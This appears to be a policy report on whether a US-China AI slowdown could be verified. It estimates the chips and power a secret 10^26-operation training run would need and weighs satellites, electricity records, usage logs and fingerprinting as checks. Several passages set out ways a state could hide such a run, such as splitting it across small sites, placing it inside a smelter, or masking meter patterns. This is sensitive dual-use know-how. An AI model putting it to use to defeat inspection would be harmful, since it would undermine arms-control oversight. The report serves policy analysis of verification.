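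Sacks was milder before the Beijing summit in May 2026. He thought talks with China were worthwhile but would have limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He also cited the 2024 nuclear pledge as a past success, though neither side can verify it. Either he changed his mind over the summer or he accepts unverified promises when they require little of the United States.

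Trump's objections are mostly about competition. In mid-September he called the people asking for an AI slowdown a negative force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The Ukrainian outlet Babel, citing Reuters, reports in *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ* that about a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on AI regulation because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Trump also claimed that Xi had agreed to leave everything as it was, though Xi reportedly favoured more regulation.

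Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks, has backed an incident channel with China, but it was not yet operating in mid-November (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). He said the Shenzhen understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how that understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

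Members of Congress disagree about whether to restrict AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (WYSO, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

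These statements combine three separate claims: that the United States cannot check what China does, that China would cheat, and that the United States should not slow down even if checks worked. The table's last column gives this report's judgement of whether reliable checks on China would answer each speaker's objection.

| Date | Speaker | Objection to a slowdown | Would reliable checks answer it? |
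|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Vance, vice president | China might not pause | Probably |
| September 2026 | Johnson, House speaker | China would overtake the United States during a moratorium | Possibly; he was discussing action by Congress alone |
| September 2026 | Sacks, presidential adviser | The United States could not verify China's promises | In part; he also says he does not want to stop |
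| September–October 2026 | Trump, president | The United States leads and should keep its lead | No |
| November 2026 | Bessent, Treasury secretary | The American lead is the best defence against Chinese models | Probably not |

### What a large training run would look like from outside

The claim that checking is impossible is easiest to test with a specific violation. Take a secret run of 10^26 operations, the size at which Biden's executive order required companies to report. Rearranging the formula from the first section gives the number of chips needed to finish in 100 days:

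N = C / (T × r × u) = 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 29,000

T is 100 days in seconds, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, of which the run achieves 40%. At about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 29 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 24,000 American homes.

Satellites would have a good chance of spotting a new building of this kind, since it is almost three times the 10-megawatt size that the open-source detection program could reliably find. Heat images might also show whether the site was running, though not what it was computing. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that researchers have not sufficiently studied deliberate efforts to hide data centres. For example, a data centre inside a large aluminium smelter would add little to the hundreds of megawatts the smelter already draws.

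Electricity records would reveal more, if China handed them over. The training run would use about 70 million kilowatt-hours, which is hard to leave out of a utility's accounts. Detailed meter readings might show whether the chips were training a model or doing other work, because thousands of chips in a training run tend to pause and restart together. But the operator could hide that pattern by using batteries or running meaningless calculations.

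Chip records would have to be very accurate to help expose a forbidden run. Epoch AI counts about 1.12 million frontier chips in China. A run on 29,000 chips would use only 2.6% of these, so an inventory with a 3% error could miss every chip in the run. The alleged smuggling scheme involving Super Micro's co-founder may have moved about 50,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 58 days. Even perfect records of the chips' locations and owners would not expose a forbidden run on declared chips.

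Inspectors could deal with that case if the agreement gave them usage records. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests that states could agree to require data centres to produce logs of their computer use. The secret run takes about 70 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to invent other work to account for them. If those hours were 5% of the work at a very large site, inspectors who reran 60 randomly chosen jobs from the log would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry, though they would also need a reliable way to recognise it.

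The same agreement would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, where they might try to steal model weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 study, notes that frontier models can be terabytes in size, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

### Hidden sites, smaller runs and better algorithms

A careful violator could divide the 29,000 chips among three buildings, each drawing slightly under 10 megawatts, which would be too small for the detection program to find. The links between the buildings would slow the work, but even if the chips achieved only 30% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the run would take 133 days, a modest delay in exchange for secrecy. Finding the run would then depend on noticing that chips were missing, or on informants or intelligence.

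Better algorithms are a harder problem because they make a cap less useful even when everyone obeys it. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match the 10^26 model with one-eighth of the operations, using about 3,600 chips for 100 days and less than 4 megawatts of power. The two sides would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

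Scher and colleagues try to address this by restricting both dangerous AI research and the scale of training. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre because a new idea can be worked out with little more than a whiteboard, but testing it usually takes chips and skilled people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states might check compliance with such limits and acknowledges that its findings could also help people evade them.

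However, no single check has to be perfect. If satellites, chip records, usage logs and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing the run, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%. The real figure would probably be lower because the checks would tend to fail together. A government that hides a building from satellites will also keep its chips out of the records and choose its staff carefully.

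Whether 87% is enough depends on what a violator stands to gain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement needs only to make cheating detectable and costly enough for compliance to be the sensible choice. Wagman has chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. A government that weighs only gains and losses would comply if

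d × L > (1 − d) × G

where d is the chance that the other side catches a violation, L is what the violator loses in that case, and G is what it gains if it succeeds. With d at 0.87, the loss needs to be only about 15% of the gain. But if Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins everything, the gain could be larger than any realistic penalty. The other side would then have to discover the run early enough to stop it or catch up. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how states should respond to a violation and what response would deter one.

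Wagman would also have the two sides agree to pause specified work when warning signs chosen in advance appeared, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, instead of agreeing to a permanent speed limit. This might be easier to negotiate, but some of the signs would be harder to verify than a compute cap. For example, only people inside a company can easily see how much of its research AI does.

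### The Cold War comparison

The contrast Sacks drew fits the late Cold War better than the early Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which War on the Rocks says required intrusive verification.

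The United States and the Soviet Union used the same approach in 1972, when they limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos. They did not agree to inspectors until the 1987 treaty that Sanders cited. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. That was 25 years after the failed talks of 1963, much longer than most advocates of an AI agreement think they have.

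The United States has also been wrong about verification before. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration declined to ratify the treaty because it considered the limit unverifiable. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each country's test site to compare their methods. The two governments then agreed on new verification terms, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

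Nuclear material is easier to check than computing in some ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, including material accounting, inspections, satellite images and environmental sampling. Chip records resemble material accounting, but computing has no close equivalent to environmental sampling, because a finished training run leaves nothing like the traces of uranium that can be wiped from a surface long after the work has stopped. Even so, the study cites researcher Mauricio Baker's conclusion that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those arms control has already managed.

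### Research that both countries could trust

Two months after the Fox interview, Shih and colleagues published their paper on verification between the United States and China. Shih's co-authors included Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, as well as Western researchers such as Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They drew on lessons from past cooperation to consider what the two countries could and could not verify together.

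The paper's first practical step is to turn a general goal, such as keeping AI safe, into a claim specific enough for inspectors to look for evidence against it. One such claim is that no cluster at the declared sites used more than 10^26 operations on one model between January and April. The paper treats its three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. In this example, inspectors might examine records, a cryptographic proof might confirm a calculation, and monitoring equipment might show that no computer was left out.

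The next step is for the two countries to develop such tools in ways that both trust, because an engineer from either country could hide a flaw in a monitoring device. According to the paper, the tools differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

The two countries have done similar work on nuclear technology. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories held exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The exchanges ended soon afterwards, amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. Joint work on AI verification would be vulnerable to similar accusations, especially while the US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

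*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing the need for trust by taking a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves an AI cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If an operator later showed inspectors a false record of the data, the record's fingerprint would not match the one taken earlier.

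The fingerprints would be only raw evidence of how the operator had used the cluster. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the computation complied with the agreement and that the operator had described it correctly. They would also need other ways to find undeclared clusters.

On this evidence, Sacks is right about the present, because the United States has no agreed access to Chinese data centres and could not reliably rule out the secret run described above, especially if China split it across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, and they caution that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may be more pressing than technical ones.

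But "impossible" is too strong if it means that no agreement could ever be verified. Harack and colleagues thought that a serious effort of about five years could make rules on known data centres verifiable. Legal scholars Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. These are forecasts and arguments, and nobody has shown that a complete system works. Still, Sacks's reported remarks do not explain which checks would fail or why, so they are not a reason to rule out work on verification.

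### Would China cheat?

Sacks has given two reasons to doubt China. He told CBS News that the Chinese would "race ahead" if the United States paused, and he told the AI companies that China was unlikely to join an agreement. Neither reason is about whether China would cheat on an agreement it had signed. In September, Beijing had criticised fear-mongering without publicly accepting or rejecting a slowdown.

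Some evidence supports the stronger charge. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but in 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said that China was violating the agreement. The agreement had no inspectors, so the case is a warning about unverified promises on technology in particular. It also shows that American intelligence agencies and private companies can sometimes detect a violation without China's help.

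The evidence on nuclear testing is more ambiguous. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site and interruptions in data from Chinese monitoring stations. It did not publish proof of a banned explosion, and the test-ban organisation in Vienna said the data were flowing normally again. China has long let in chemical weapons inspectors, which counts in its favour, but a frontier AI model would give it a much stronger incentive to cheat than chemical weapons do.

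Governments that suspect cheating usually demand more checks. Scher and colleagues say verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Wagman notes that Beijing may also suspect Washington, and would have every reason to abandon an agreement if it believed American laboratories were secretly continuing their work. Chinese officials can also point out that the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

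### Would the United States slow down if the checks worked?

Trump objects to an agreement because he wants the United States to stay ahead, and he would still want that if inspections worked. Working inspections might even make an agreement less attractive to him, since American companies would have to obey it too. Sacks's position is similar, despite his remark about verification. He told CBS News that the risks were manageable and that he did not want to stop.

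If advanced AI is the best defence against attacks by other AI, as Bessent suggests, a country that slows its AI development becomes more exposed to criminals and to governments outside the agreement, even if its main rival complies. An agreement could exempt some defensive work, but inspectors would find it hard to distinguish that work from the training the agreement was meant to limit.

Those who favour a slowdown reply that the lead is worth little if nobody can control the systems. Wagman argues that neither government benefits from losing control of AI that can copy itself or evade oversight, so they could agree to prevent that without settling their other disputes. This argument is strongest for people who think loss of control is likely. Sacks considers the fear a "panic", so he sees less to gain from a mutual slowdown, even if it could be verified well.

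The public is more worried about AI than the administration is. In an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). The published result does not show how many of them would support a treaty with China, or what proof of Chinese compliance they would want first.
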